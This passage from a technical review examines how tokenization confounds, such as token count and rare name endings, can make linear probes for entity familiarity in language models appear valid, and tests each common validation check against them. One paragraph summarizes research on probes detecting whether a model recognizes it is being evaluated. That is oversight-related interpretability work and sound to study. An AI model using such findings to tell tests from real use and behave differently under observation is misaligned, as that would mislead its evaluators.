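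They fine-tuned each model on Social IQa, a multiple-choice test about everyday social situations whose correct answers should rarely depend on people's names. They then inserted the names into nearly five million questions with generated wrong answers and recorded how often the model chose a wrong answer containing a particular word. With "Nichelle" in the question, for instance, BERT chose a wrong answer containing "violent" in 183 of 5,457 cases. Each name received a vector of these error rates, computed from the model's answers rather than its activations, with 736 entries for BERT and 660 for the other models.

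To test whether two groups of names differed, An and Rudinger averaged three randomly chosen vectors from each group to get its centre, then assigned every name to the nearer centre. For BERT, accuracy was close to 1.0, against about 0.5 by chance, for almost all pairs of groups, including pairs that matched in race and gender but differed in token count.

Race and gender also remained separable when token count was fixed. For example, the method perfectly separated single-token names of Black women from those of white women. It failed in only a few cases, one of which was separating single-token names of Asian men from those of Asian women. RoBERTa and GPT-2 showed the same trend, but more weakly. Fine-tuning BERT on data in which every group of names appeared equally often didn't remove the differences, which suggests that they arose mainly in pretraining.

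A name can affect the answers only through the activations that its tokens produce, so the activations must carry something that varies with token count, though this may be the name's frequency rather than the split itself. An and Rudinger matched names on race and gender but not on corpus frequency, and single-token names were more frequent on average. Names with two and three tokens had similar frequencies, so frequency is less likely to explain differences between those groups.

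### Token identity in deeper layers

The first term of the probe score is the same at every layer, but each layer adds other terms to the score. Several studies have measured how much of the token's identity remains readable as these terms accumulate.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models to predict a word's lexeme, such as "walk" for "walked". For words with several tokens, they probed the final one. In English, linear probes had accuracies of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers and got worse with depth, most sharply in models like BERT and least in large models that generate text. The probes did almost as well when trained to predict a random label for each word form instead. A linear probe on the early layers can therefore learn nearly any label for a word by identifying its form, as a confounded probe for familiarity would.

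*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* trained linear probes on ordinary text for each layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token, the three before it and the next one. It then applied the probes to names in factual prompts that the model had completed correctly (5,063 prompts for Llama-2-7b). At the last token of multi-token names, the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell steeply in the early layers. The same happened at the last token of ordinary multi-token words, but not at the first or middle tokens of names.

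This erasure makes it harder for a probe in the middle layers to identify the fragment a well-known name ends in, but it also creates another tokenization cue. When a name was a single token, probes at that token could still identify the previous token, which lies outside the name, nearly 100 percent of the time. The degree of erasure therefore differs between one-token names and longer ones, and a probe for familiarity could use that difference.

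The experiments covered only entities familiar to the models. If models erase the fragments of invented names less thoroughly, rare endings would remain readable in invented names after they had faded in familiar ones. A probe that separated the two classes would then rely partly on recognition, because the model would have treated the familiar name as a unit, and partly on which fragments remained.

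Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict the current token across the full depth of newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They probed every position in ordinary text, not only the ends of names. Accuracy started high in the earliest layers, dropped to its lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered later and fell again near the output.

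They also tested how wording affects the similarity between activations. One item consists of "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from". A model passes if the first sentence is closer to its paraphrase than either of them is to the distractor. Failures occurred at every depth, but less often in later layers. In models not trained specifically to compare meanings, the final token's activation did consistently worse on such items than the average over all tokens. The decomposition of the activation suggests that this is partly because the first sentence and the distractor both end in "from", so their final activations start from the same embedding, while the paraphrase ends in "to".

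The studies agree that token identity is easiest to read in the first layers and much harder to read by the middle. Rizwan and colleagues found a partial recovery in later layers, whereas *Token Erasure* reported that accuracy for current and previous tokens in ordinary text declined gradually through Llama-2-7b. The studies used different models, probes and positions, so either pattern could hold for the names in a particular experiment.

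The drop in token identity decoding in the middle layers also gives only limited protection against these confounds. Identifying a token means choosing one from tens of thousands of vocabulary entries, while a confounded probe only has to distinguish common endings from rare ones, or short names from long ones. An activation could lose a token's exact identity but keep its position along a direction that tracks frequency. Neither study measured whether rarity or token count remains readable. In Rizwan and colleagues' tests, errors caused by shared wording were most frequent around the same middle layers where token identity was hardest to decode.

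### Choosing a layer and a reading position

A probe on the embedding layer can use only the name's final token and, in models like GPT-2, that token's position. If it separates familiar from invented names nearly perfectly, their endings or token counts are enough to explain the result. Probes on the next few layers are almost as vulnerable to this confound, because the model is still combining the name's tokens. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* reports that this takes one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding and five to ten in models with learned position vectors.

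Middle layers are a better choice for a familiarity probe. If the separation between familiar and unfamiliar names grows toward the middle layers while token identity becomes harder to read, it probably doesn't depend on exact token identity alone, although rarity and token count could still explain it. Choosing the layer with the highest AUROC doesn't solve the problem, because that may be the layer where the tokenization difference is clearest. Cross-validation won't reveal this confound if the held-out names have the same difference.

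Probe results also depend on which part of the activation a researcher reads. The attention output at the final token doesn't contain that token's embedding as a separate term. Li and Subramani found that lexeme accuracy in the middle layers was about 0.2 to 0.4 for attention outputs, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for the full activation. Attention outputs can still contain information about the earlier fragments and the token count, and they may also contain less information about the person.

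Averaging over all tokens of a name reduces the weight of the final token but adds the embeddings of the others. If a familiar name splits into two common tokens and an invented name splits into one common token and three rare ones, rare tokens make up none of the first average and three quarters of the second. Reading activations at the end of the prompt makes the embedding term identical for every name, since all prompts end in the same token, but attention can still carry information about the split to that position.

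## Tests that a confounded probe still passes

Researchers usually support a probe by showing that it separates its training names, works on held-out names, beats shuffled labels and passes a control task. Sometimes they also show that it transfers to other kinds of entity, or that its direction changes the model's behaviour. Each result rules out some other explanation of a high score, but a probe that relies on a tokenization confound can produce all of them.

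### Separating the training names

A straight line can separate any three points in a plane into two classes, however they are labelled, unless the points all lie on one line. No line can separate the four corners of a square if each pair of opposite corners forms a class, but a plane can if one corner is lifted out of the square's plane. Each extra dimension allows one more point, so a linear probe in D dimensions can fit every two-class labelling of D + 1 points in general position, meaning with no accidental alignments.

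A probe on the smallest Bielik model has 1,536 weights and a constant. To separate 84 names perfectly, it's enough to solve 84 equations:

w·h_i + b = y_i, for i = 1, …, 84

Here h_i is the activation for name i, and y_i is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. With 1,537 unknowns, these equations have infinitely many solutions for each of the 2^84 possible labellings, provided the activations are in general position. Randomly assigned labels would therefore also give perfect separation.

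Cover's theorem extends this to larger numbers of points. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) presents it for boundaries through the origin, and *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (2024) adds the constant b by appending a 1 to every data point. The share of all labellings of N points that a linear probe can then fit is

2^(1−N) × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, D)]

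where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For four points in a plane, this gives 7/8, or 14 of the 16 labellings. In 1,536 dimensions, the share is 1 for up to 1,537 names and only falls to one half at 3,074.

Activations are not always in general position. At the embedding layer, two names that end in the same token have the same activation at that token, so no probe can separate them if their labels differ. A strong penalty on large weights can also prevent a perfect fit. But perfect separation is common. *RAPTOR* (2026), a paper on training linear probes, examined six probing datasets at 28 layers each and found that a linear classifier could fit the training set without error in 152 of the 168 cases. Perfect separation of the training set is therefore almost no evidence that a probe has found either a concept or a confound.

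### Held-out names and shuffled labels

A probe that has only memorized labels assigned by coin toss scores about 50 percent on held-out names, so testing on them reveals the problem. A probe that has learned a real but irrelevant difference between the groups can still pass this test. Suppose 36 of 40 famous names end in a common token, and 36 of 40 invented names end in a rare one. A probe that detects only the ending classifies about 90 percent of the names correctly in both the training and held-out folds.

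A confidence interval around this figure accounts only for sampling error. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.97 with 80 names, and from 0.893 to 0.907 with 8,000 names built in the same way. The larger dataset gives a more precise estimate of how well the ending predicts the label.

A permutation test repeats the whole analysis many times with randomly shuffled labels and counts how often the shuffled data score as high as the real data. It can also correct for choosing the best of many layers if the researcher repeats that choice for every shuffle, as Brzezinka did to obtain floors of 0.72 to 0.74 for his probe. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe the test as assessing whether the classifier has found a real class structure in the data, and a difference in final tokens is such a structure. Shuffling mixes common and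 rare endings evenly between the two classes, so it removes the label's link to the confound as well as to the concept. A confounded probe therefore easily beats the shuffled versions, and the test correctly rejects chance.

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to predict whether a problem was meant to test deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning. They took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one for each kind of reasoning. At layer 32 of 40, the probes reached 100 percent accuracy in five-fold cross-validation, and a test with 5,000 permutations gave p < 0.0002. But each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so a probe for "deductive" has the same labels as a probe for "taken from LogiQA". The benchmarks also differ in vocabulary, subject and number of answer options.

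Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove from the activations whatever the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response could predict. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, where chance is 33.3, and they conclude that format explains the entire separation. That conclusion is too strong, because removing what the benchmark predicts roughly equalizes the average activation of the three classes and leaves a linear probe almost nothing to use. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent three kinds of reasoning. They acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal along with format, and they leave a regression without the benchmark to future work. Their data show that a probe can be perfectly accurate and highly significant without establishing whether it detects reasoning or format. A name experiment has the same problem when token patterns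 and familiarity coincide completely.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a less extreme case. It trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter model to predict which prompts would "derail" the model's response. From layer 16 on, the probes beat all 200 shuffled runs of a permutation test, and their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) levelled off at 0.83 to 0.87. The same kind of probe still reached 0.72 on a one-billion-parameter model that never produced such responses. Much of the signal that passed the permutation test therefore came from the prompts themselves, probably from their ambiguity. The remaining 14 points are harder to attribute, because a larger model may represent the same prompt in more detail.

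A permutation test can detect a confound if the researcher shuffles labels only among examples with similar values of the confounding variable. In *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, Chaibub Neto (2018) applies this method to medical classifiers, such as one that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from a phone's motion sensor when the patients are older than the healthy participants. Shuffling the diagnoses among people of similar age breaks any direct link between diagnosis and movement but preserves the link that runs through age.

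In the example with 80 names, the equivalent is to shuffle labels separately among the 40 names with common endings and the 40 with rare ones. After every shuffle, the first group still has 36 "famous" labels and the second still has four, so a probe that detects only the ending keeps scoring about 90 percent, and its score on the real labels no longer stands out. A probe that scored 98 percent on the real labels would have to be using something besides the ending.

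Chaibub Neto shows both outcomes with simulated data. When the classifier could detect only the confounder, its AUROC was about 0.75 and the restricted test gave p = 0.59. When the disease also affected the measurements, the AUROC was about 0.98, the restricted shuffles centred near 0.9, and p was below 0.0001. The method covers only confounders that someone has measured, and it understates their effect if the groups are too coarse, such as "one token" and "more than one". It also has no power when the confound is complete. If all 40 famous names end in common tokens and all 40 invented names end in rare ones, each group contains a single label, so shuffling within groups leaves the labels unchanged.

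### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe might learn a task by itself, by memorizing a label for every word, even if the activations reveal little beyond which word is present. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. Their main example is tagging each word in English text with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every distinct word and applied it wherever that word occurred. If "cat" drew the tag for adverbs, the right answer for "cat" was always "adverb". Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. They define

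selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally good at tagging, but the MLP can also learn 92.8 percent of an arbitrary assignment, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. The comparison also helps in choosing a layer. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate (96.6 percent) but more selective (31.4), probably because the word's identity is harder to recover there.

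Researchers still use the method. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds its control task for part-of-speech tags in the same two steps. But selectivity measures a probe's capacity to memorize, and a confounded probe doesn't need to memorize. The rule "rare ending means invented" covers every name, whereas with random labels the probe has to learn each name's label separately. A probe that follows the rule will therefore score high on the real labels and low on the random ones, which gives it excellent selectivity. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, but this follows only if nothing else separates the classes.

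In a typical name experiment, the control task may not even test memorization. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can beat chance on the control task only for words that also occurred in its training data. If each name appears once, a held-out name has a random label that the probe can't predict from the training data. Control accuracy is then about 50 percent for any probe, and selectivity is held-out accuracy minus 50 percentage points. The control is informative only when the same name appears in several prompts, some of them in the training set.

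Assigning the random labels by final token instead of by name would test the confound more directly. High control accuracy would show that the probe can recognize individual final tokens, but low accuracy would not rule out the confound. Different final tokens can all be rare, and a probe can use that rarity without recognizing any particular token.

Two other papers criticize control tasks on different grounds. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most frequent label for new words. This makes the task very different from natural language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when its probes were applied to a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore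 depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the probe can read word identity from the activations.

### Transfer to another kind of entity

If a probe trained on athletes also separates famous from invented musicians, it can't depend on anything specific to athletes, such as associations with sport or a suffix that all the invented athletes share. In Brzezinka's study, probes transferred between four kinds of entity with a mean AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, depending on the model. But if the tokenizer splits the names of invented musicians the same way it splits those of invented athletes, a probe that detects rare fragments transfers just as well. A transfer test can detect this confound only if the second set breaks the link between tokens and labels, and changing the subject alone doesn't do that.

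Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, describes the same weakness in research on whether models internally distinguish test questions from ordinary use. Earlier probes for this had generalized across datasets, but the datasets rarely separated whether a prompt was a test from whether it was formatted like one. She trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' requests, with 1,076 prompts in each class and matched lengths. She then had another model rewrite user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. At layer 24, the probe classified 94.5 percent of the rewritten requests as evaluation, and none of the prompts in a conversational test set. When the requests were rewritten in a formal academic tone with their structure unchanged, the probe classified almost none as evaluation, so it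 was responding to layout rather than style.

One can object that a user's request becomes a real test question when it is rewritten with four answer options, so the model is right to treat it as one. This objection applies less to invented names, because writing a name with different tokens doesn't make the person famous.

A probe that fails such a test may still have been trained on activations that contain the concept. Suppose the model represents familiarity and common tokens along separate directions, and the probe adds 1 to its score for familiarity and 2 for common tokens. On the training data, familiar names score 3 and invented ones 0. In a second set with the token pattern reversed, familiar names with rare endings score 1 and invented names with common endings score 2. The AUROC falls from 1 to 0, although the model represents familiarity in both sets. Devbunova found something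 similar when she trained a new probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. It misclassified only 7.2 percent of the rewritten requests and recognized every conversational test prompt. The second result calls for some caution because those prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, which the probe may have learned to identify.

### Steering

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it generates text. If the answers change, the direction affects behaviour. Comparing it with random directions of the same length shows whether any change of that size would have had as large an effect.

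Steering a model by adding a direction to its activations, like removing a probe's direction, can change the answers without showing what the direction represents. A common choice of direction is the average activation of one class minus the average of the other. If all familiar names have common endings and all invented names have rare ones, that difference is u + v, and adding it pushes the activations along both directions. If the model then stops refusing to answer, the change may come from u or from v. A model could plausibly learn in training to treat rare fragments as a reason for caution, since names that contain them usually belong to obscure people. Ferrando and colleagues' steering with their features for known and unknown entities likewise establishes an effect on behaviour, but other checks are needed to show what the features represent.

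A failed steering experiment is ambiguous too. In the reasoning experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, steering from one kind of reasoning toward another corrected 40.0 percent of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7 percent for 20 random directions (p = 0.286). They had at most 15 problems to steer, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Norlandia and Vanuatu

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, report a probe that detects invented entities perfectly and steering that mostly fails. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it 50 questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. Other invented entities include the country Karvistan, the substance Pyrithanium and the Zumareth Protocol. They scored each question with a probe trained on the other 99, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. The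 AUROC was 1.000 from layer 5 on. They found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active for 88 percent of the invented entities and none of the real ones.

Galeone and colleagues do little to control for surface differences. Their 100 random directions and 10 irrelevant ones are controls for steering and don't bear on detection. They report no baseline based on token count or final tokens, although a tokenizer would probably split names like Pyrithanium into unusual pieces.

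One of the paper's results works as a surface baseline, although the paper lists it among the ways the model detects its own uncertainty. The norm of the entity token's input embedding, which was lower for unknown entities, distinguished invented entities from real ones with 83 percent accuracy. But an input embedding depends only on its own token. In the paper's example, the model's late layers predict the fragment "Nor" after the question about Norlandia, so the tokenizer apparently splits that name, and no single piece can carry information about whether the country exists. The 83 percent accuracy probably reflects how rare the tokens are.

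Galeone and colleagues consider whether the probe uses surface features of the prompt. They respond that one attention head also separates common from obscure real entities, with an AUROC of 0.993. They call these two groups "surface-matched" but give no figures for the matching, and tokenizers also tend to split obscure real names differently from common ones.

A better argument against a pure artifact comes from a direction they built without the name lists, which therefore can't have absorbed the names' token patterns during probe training. They subtracted the output weights for confident opening words such as "The" and "Paris" from those for cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". Activations for invented entities lay further along this direction than those for real ones, and the two groups separated almost perfectly. The tokens could still cause this difference if rare fragments make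 cautious openings more likely.

When Galeone and colleagues steered the model, adding the difference between the class averages reduced refusals and so increased fabrication. They remark that this direction captured differences in prompt structure. Amplifying the sparse autoencoder feature up to 50 times had no effect on refusals. The direction built from cautious words cut fabricated answers from about 70 to 40 percent. It lies at about 83 degrees to a similar direction built from words of refusal. The researchers conclude that detecting an invented entity and acting on that detection are separate abilities. A tokenization confound would also explain why the fitted direction detects well and steers badly, since there is no reason pushing a model toward "rare fragments" should make it decline to answer.

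Rotating the cautious direction by 15 degrees toward refusal worked even better. On a separate set of 115 questions, refusals rose from 40 to 73 percent for 30 entities with obviously invented names, and from 13 to 60 percent for 30 less obvious inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora. The model correctly answered 60 percent of the ten questions about real entities whose names sound invented, such as Vanuatu, both with and without steering. Across all 55 questions about real entities, steering caused one false refusal.

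The ten names show that the intervention doesn't make the model refuse whenever a name sounds odd. They could also have tested the probe, especially if their tokens resembled those of the invented names, but Galeone and colleagues don't report the probe's scores for them. We therefore don't know whether the probe groups Vanuatu with France or with Norlandia.

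## Surface baselines and matched names

A surface baseline measures how well the text alone separates two classes. The researcher trains a classifier on properties of the names or their tokens, without activations, and scores it on the probe's task. Galeone and colleagues' probe separated real from invented entities with an AUROC of 1.0. If a surface baseline had matched that score, the probe's result would be no evidence that the model represents whether an entity exists, because any activation that preserved the tokens would allow the same separation.

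### From token count to spelling

The simplest baseline ranks names by token count alone. The only choice to make is whether shorter or longer names count as familiar, and it should be based on the training names. This ranking can fail even when token count identifies every name's class. For example, if every familiar name has three tokens, and half the invented names have two and the other half four, the AUROC is 0.5. A classifier that treats each count as a separate category avoids this problem.

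The next baseline uses the final token, where researchers usually read the activation. A classifier can receive the token's identity as a set of yes-or-no features, one for each ending in the training names. These features are all zero for an ending that occurs only in the held-out names, so identity alone can miss a general difference between common and rare endings. The token's log frequency captures that difference in a single number. Researchers can count the token directly if the model's training data is public. Otherwise, its place in the order of BPE merges is a rough substitute, because the algorithm merges the most frequent pairs first.

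A third baseline uses all the tokens in the name, together with their average and lowest log frequency. It includes the lowest because a name can end in a common token and still contain a rare one. This classifier usually has far more features than there are names in the dataset, so it needs a penalty on large weights. Researchers should choose the strength of the penalty using only the training folds.

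The last baseline uses character n-grams, which are short sequences of letters that ignore token boundaries. If one invented surname ends in the token "wicz" and another in "icz", the endings are unrelated as token features, but both contain the n-gram "icz". If n-grams succeed where the token baselines fail, this suggests that the lists share spelling patterns that the tokenizer splits in different ways.

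Each baseline has to use the same folds and measure of separation as the probe. Names that share a surname or came from the same template belong in the same fold, since near-duplicates in different folds can inflate the results of both the probe and the baseline.

Even a fair comparison is easy to over-interpret. A probe that beats the baseline may be using a surface property that the baseline left out. If the baseline does as well as the probe, surface properties are enough to separate the classes, but the probe may still rely on something else.

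### Twenty names

In the following constructed example, ten familiar and ten invented names differ in their token counts.

| Tokens in the name | Familiar names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 |

Pairing each familiar name with each invented name gives 100 pairs. The seven familiar names with two tokens have fewer tokens than all ten invented names, which accounts for 70 pairs. The three familiar names with three tokens have fewer than the eight invented names with four, which adds 24. The other six pairs are ties, and each counts as half. Token count therefore has an AUROC of (94 + 3)/100 = 0.97. The rule "four tokens means invented" classifies 18 of the 20 names correctly.

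A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 on these names does no better than counting tokens. Even a perfect probe might outperform the count only on the six tied pairs.

The researcher can remove the cue by keeping only the names with three tokens. Token count is then the same for every name, so its AUROC is 0.5. But only five names remain, three familiar and two invented, so even a perfect score would be very weak evidence. Random scores would perfectly separate the familiar names from the invented ones one time in ten, or one time in five if the researcher reports the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, as Brzezinka does.

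Matching therefore requires many more names than it keeps. If the proportions stayed the same, a researcher would need 140 familiar and 210 invented names to get 42 three-token names in each class. It's easier to keep generating invented names until their token counts match those of the familiar names, because the number of famous people is limited. But two-token invented names are usually combinations like "Arnold Fisher" that real people share.

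### What probes add to text baselines

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), the choice of baseline greatly affects how much a probe appears to find. Kazei gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions and recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt, before it began to answer. He trained probes to predict whether the model would answer correctly and, if not, whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer.

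Four baseline classifiers used the same five folds as the probes but no activations. The first used the words and two-word sequences in the question. The second used eight measurements, such as the question's length, its number of capitalized words, and whether it mentioned a year. The third added the question's subject area, and the fourth also added its category (well-known fact, obscure fact, or fact from after the model's training cutoff).

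| Prediction | Always guessing the larger class | Best text baseline | Probe | Probe minus baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | 0.732 | 0.820 | 0.894 | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, post-cutoff questions only | 0.626 | 0.774 | 0.870 | +9.6 |
| Correct or not, all questions | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.824 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, pre-cutoff questions only | 0.527 | 0.818 | 0.848 | +3.0 |
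| Correct or not, obscure questions only | 0.667 | 0.830 | 0.805 | −2.5 |

On pre-cutoff questions, the correctness probe was only 3.0 points better than the best text baseline, less than the 3.8-point standard deviation between folds. It was 32.1 points better than guessing the larger class, which would normally count as a strong result. On obscure questions, the text baseline did better than the probe. The refusal probe's 7.4-point advantage was almost four times its standard deviation.

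Kazei notes that the comparison slightly favours the probe, because its score is the best from 29 layers while the baselines' scores are the best from four classifiers. The probe could therefore lead by a couple of points without any signal. The margin also depends on the labels. When a stricter grader with web search relabelled the answers, the refusal probe's advantage over the word baseline fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, while the correctness probe's rose from 6.0 to 9.8.

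The results also vary between models. The refusal probe's advantage was 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B but 2.2 points on Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the variation between folds. A baseline result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both receive the same questions.

None of these baselines would reliably detect a tokenization confound. They count words, characters and digits but not tokens, and a word-based classifier can't generalize from a rare name that occurs in only one question. Experiments on names need a baseline that uses features from the model's own tokenizer.

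Kazei's refusal probe also shows that beating a surface baseline doesn't establish what a probe detects. When he converted the probe's direction into scores for the next token, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". Most of the model's refusals open with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", so he concludes that the probe detects the opening the model is about to produce rather than a general form of self-knowledge. A familiarity probe at the end of a prompt could also separate names by detecting the first word of the model's upcoming answer.

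A text baseline becomes more informative when the researcher also tests it on examples where the surface cue points to the wrong class. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with probes for what a user's request requires. Each request has three yes-or-no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. They trained probes for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,600 requests and counted a prediction as correct only if all three labels were right.

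| Classifier | 920 ordinary requests (%) | 220 misleading requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8 | 58.2–62.3 |
| Words and two-word sequences | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| Words and character n-grams | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1 | 37.3 |

One misleading request mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests searching a live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. Another model wrote these requests, and a second checked that each had a clear correct label and an identifiable misleading cue.

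The Llama probe beat the best text baseline by only eight points on ordinary requests, but by nearly 22 points on misleading ones. The contrast is clearest on the 70 requests with a misleading cue about processing. On the processing label, the word baseline classified 44.3 percent of these requests correctly, which is worse than chance, while the Llama probe classified 67.1 percent correctly. A probe that used only the same cues as the word baseline would have made the same mistakes.

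The probe still lost more than 30 points between the two test sets, perhaps partly because it relies on some of the misleading cues and partly because the requests are harder. Choo and colleagues treat the requests as a targeted stress test, not a full measure of robustness.

The sentence-embedding baseline would need a different interpretation in a name experiment, because it uses the output of E5, a separate language model whose training data probably also included famous names. If E5's embeddings separated famous from invented names, the reason might be that its training included information about the famous people. A surface baseline for familiarity should use only information that someone could compute without knowing anything about the people named.

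### Removing the effect of length

Matching discards data, so researchers sometimes keep every example and adjust for the confound with a partial correlation, as Nishida and colleagues did in their study of entity names. If x is the probe's score, y is the label (1 for familiar names and 0 for invented ones) and z is the token count,

r(x, y given z) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) × r(y, z)] / √[(1 − r(x, z)²) × (1 − r(y, z)²)]

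Each r on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the quantities. The product in the numerator is the correlation that x and y would have if token count were their only link.

For the twenty names above, familiarity and token count have a correlation of −0.87. Suppose a probe's scores have a correlation of −0.90 with token count. If the scores' correlation with familiarity is 0.78, the product of those two values, their partial correlation with familiarity, controlling for token count, is zero. If the scores' correlation with familiarity is 0.85, the partial correlation is about 0.3.

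Li, Wu and Cui (2026) used this adjustment in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, which tested whether the number of separate statements in a sentence can be predicted from its embedding, a single vector that represents the whole sentence. Length was an unusually strong confound because longer sentences usually contain more statements. Li, Wu and Cui trained linear probes on 5,062 Wikipedia sentences in which human annotators had marked the statements, then tested the probes on another 539.

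| Predictor | Rank correlation with the human count | After adjustment for token count | Same-length pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.810 | −0.04 | – |
| Probe on MiniLM (2021) | 0.827 | 0.490 | 69.8 |
| Probe on Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B | 0.768 | 0.399 | 66.9 |
| Probe on Qwen3-Embedding 4B | 0.789 | 0.455 | 71.0 |
| Counter based on parts of speech | 0.659 | −0.179 | 41.6 |

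Token count had a higher raw correlation with the reference count than two of the three probes did. Its correlation was also higher than the 0.735 between two annotators' counts. After the adjustment, token count no longer predicted the reference count, while the probes kept correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. The raw scores alone would not have distinguished a predictor that only tracks length from one that carries further information.

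A partial correlation removes only the linear effect of token count. If a model responded to whether a name was one token or more than one, but not to further differences in length, the adjustment would leave part of the confound in place. Li and colleagues therefore added a stricter comparison, using all 2,341 pairs of test sentences with the same number of tokens but different human counts, and recorded how often each predictor ranked the two sentences correctly. Token count can't help a predictor rank these pairs, so chance is 50 percent.

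The confidence intervals for this comparison extend only about two points on each side, which is probably too narrow because they treat the pairs as independent. The pairs come from 539 sentences, so the same sentence can appear in many of them. The comparison also controls only for length, so a probe could still use commas or conjunctions, which often separate the statements in a sentence.

For familiar and invented names, the equivalent is an AUROC that uses only pairs with the same token count. Names of any length contribute if both classes contain names of that length. In the twenty-name example, only six of the 100 pairs qualify because the two classes barely overlap in token count, and this measure can't correct that.

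Li and colleagues also describe a pilot study that they retracted. They held out one of 48 sentences at a time for testing, but had already used all 48 to whiten the embeddings (rescale them so that every direction has the same variance). Because there were far more dimensions than sentences, this leaked the held-out sentence's position relative to the others and let the probe nearly reproduce its label. In the pilot, a modern encoder appeared far better than an old one, with partial correlations of 0.58 and 0.14, but in the larger study the old encoder was slightly better. Name experiments are often about as small as this pilot, so any rescaling or removal of directions should also use only the training folds.

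### Matched controls

The baseline can also be matched. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied when the output embeddings of Pythia-160M begin to group words by meaning. For 35 categories from WordNet, a lexical database, they trained probes to pick out the category's tokens, such as animal names, and tested them on unseen tokens. The median balanced accuracy rose from 0.499 before the model's training to 0.874 at the end.

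Words for animals may also differ from other words in how common or how long they are, so the probes might detect those differences instead. He and colleagues used three controls for this:

- They trained a classifier on five properties of each token alone: its frequency, its length, the length of its output vector, whether it begins with a space, and its general type.
- They trained probes to recognize random sets of tokens matched to the category on such properties.
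- They shuffled the category labels among tokens with similar properties, much as Chaibub Neto's test shuffles diagnoses among people of similar age.

The classifier that used only the five properties predicted some categories well early in training, but from step 512 onward the real probes had higher median accuracy. By that step, 33 of the 35 categories were also easier to recognize than 95 percent of the matched random sets and 95 percent of the shuffled labellings, and by step 1,000 all 35 were. Keeping variants such as "dog" and "Dog" on the same side of the split lowered the final median only to 0.841.

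The matched random sets would adapt well to names. A researcher could select invented names from a large pool so that their token counts and endings resemble those of the famous names, then train a probe to separate them from the other invented names. No name in either group is familiar, so any accuracy the probe reaches comes from the text and its tokens. If a probe for real familiarity does no better, the text and tokens are enough to explain its score.

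In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) matched the examples themselves, which shows how misleading a tie between a probe and its baseline can be. They gave Qwen2.5-7B pairs of names in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi, and asked whether both names belonged to the same person. Each positive pair combines a person's usual name with an alias, birth name or pseudonym. In the negative pairs, the second name belongs to another person, nearly always one with the same occupation.

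Two names for the same person often share a word or some spelling, while names of different people usually don't. Gopal and colleagues therefore built a baseline from five measures of the strings: overall similarity, token overlap, character overlap, difference in length, and whether the final tokens match. The baseline's balanced accuracy was 0.933 with Marathi prompts. A probe on the model's activations, trained on the same kind of pairs in Latin script, reached 0.925.

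They then replaced the negative pairs with ones whose names were about as similar to each other as the names in the positive pairs, and retrained both classifiers.

| Language of the prompt | Negative pairs | Probe | String baseline |
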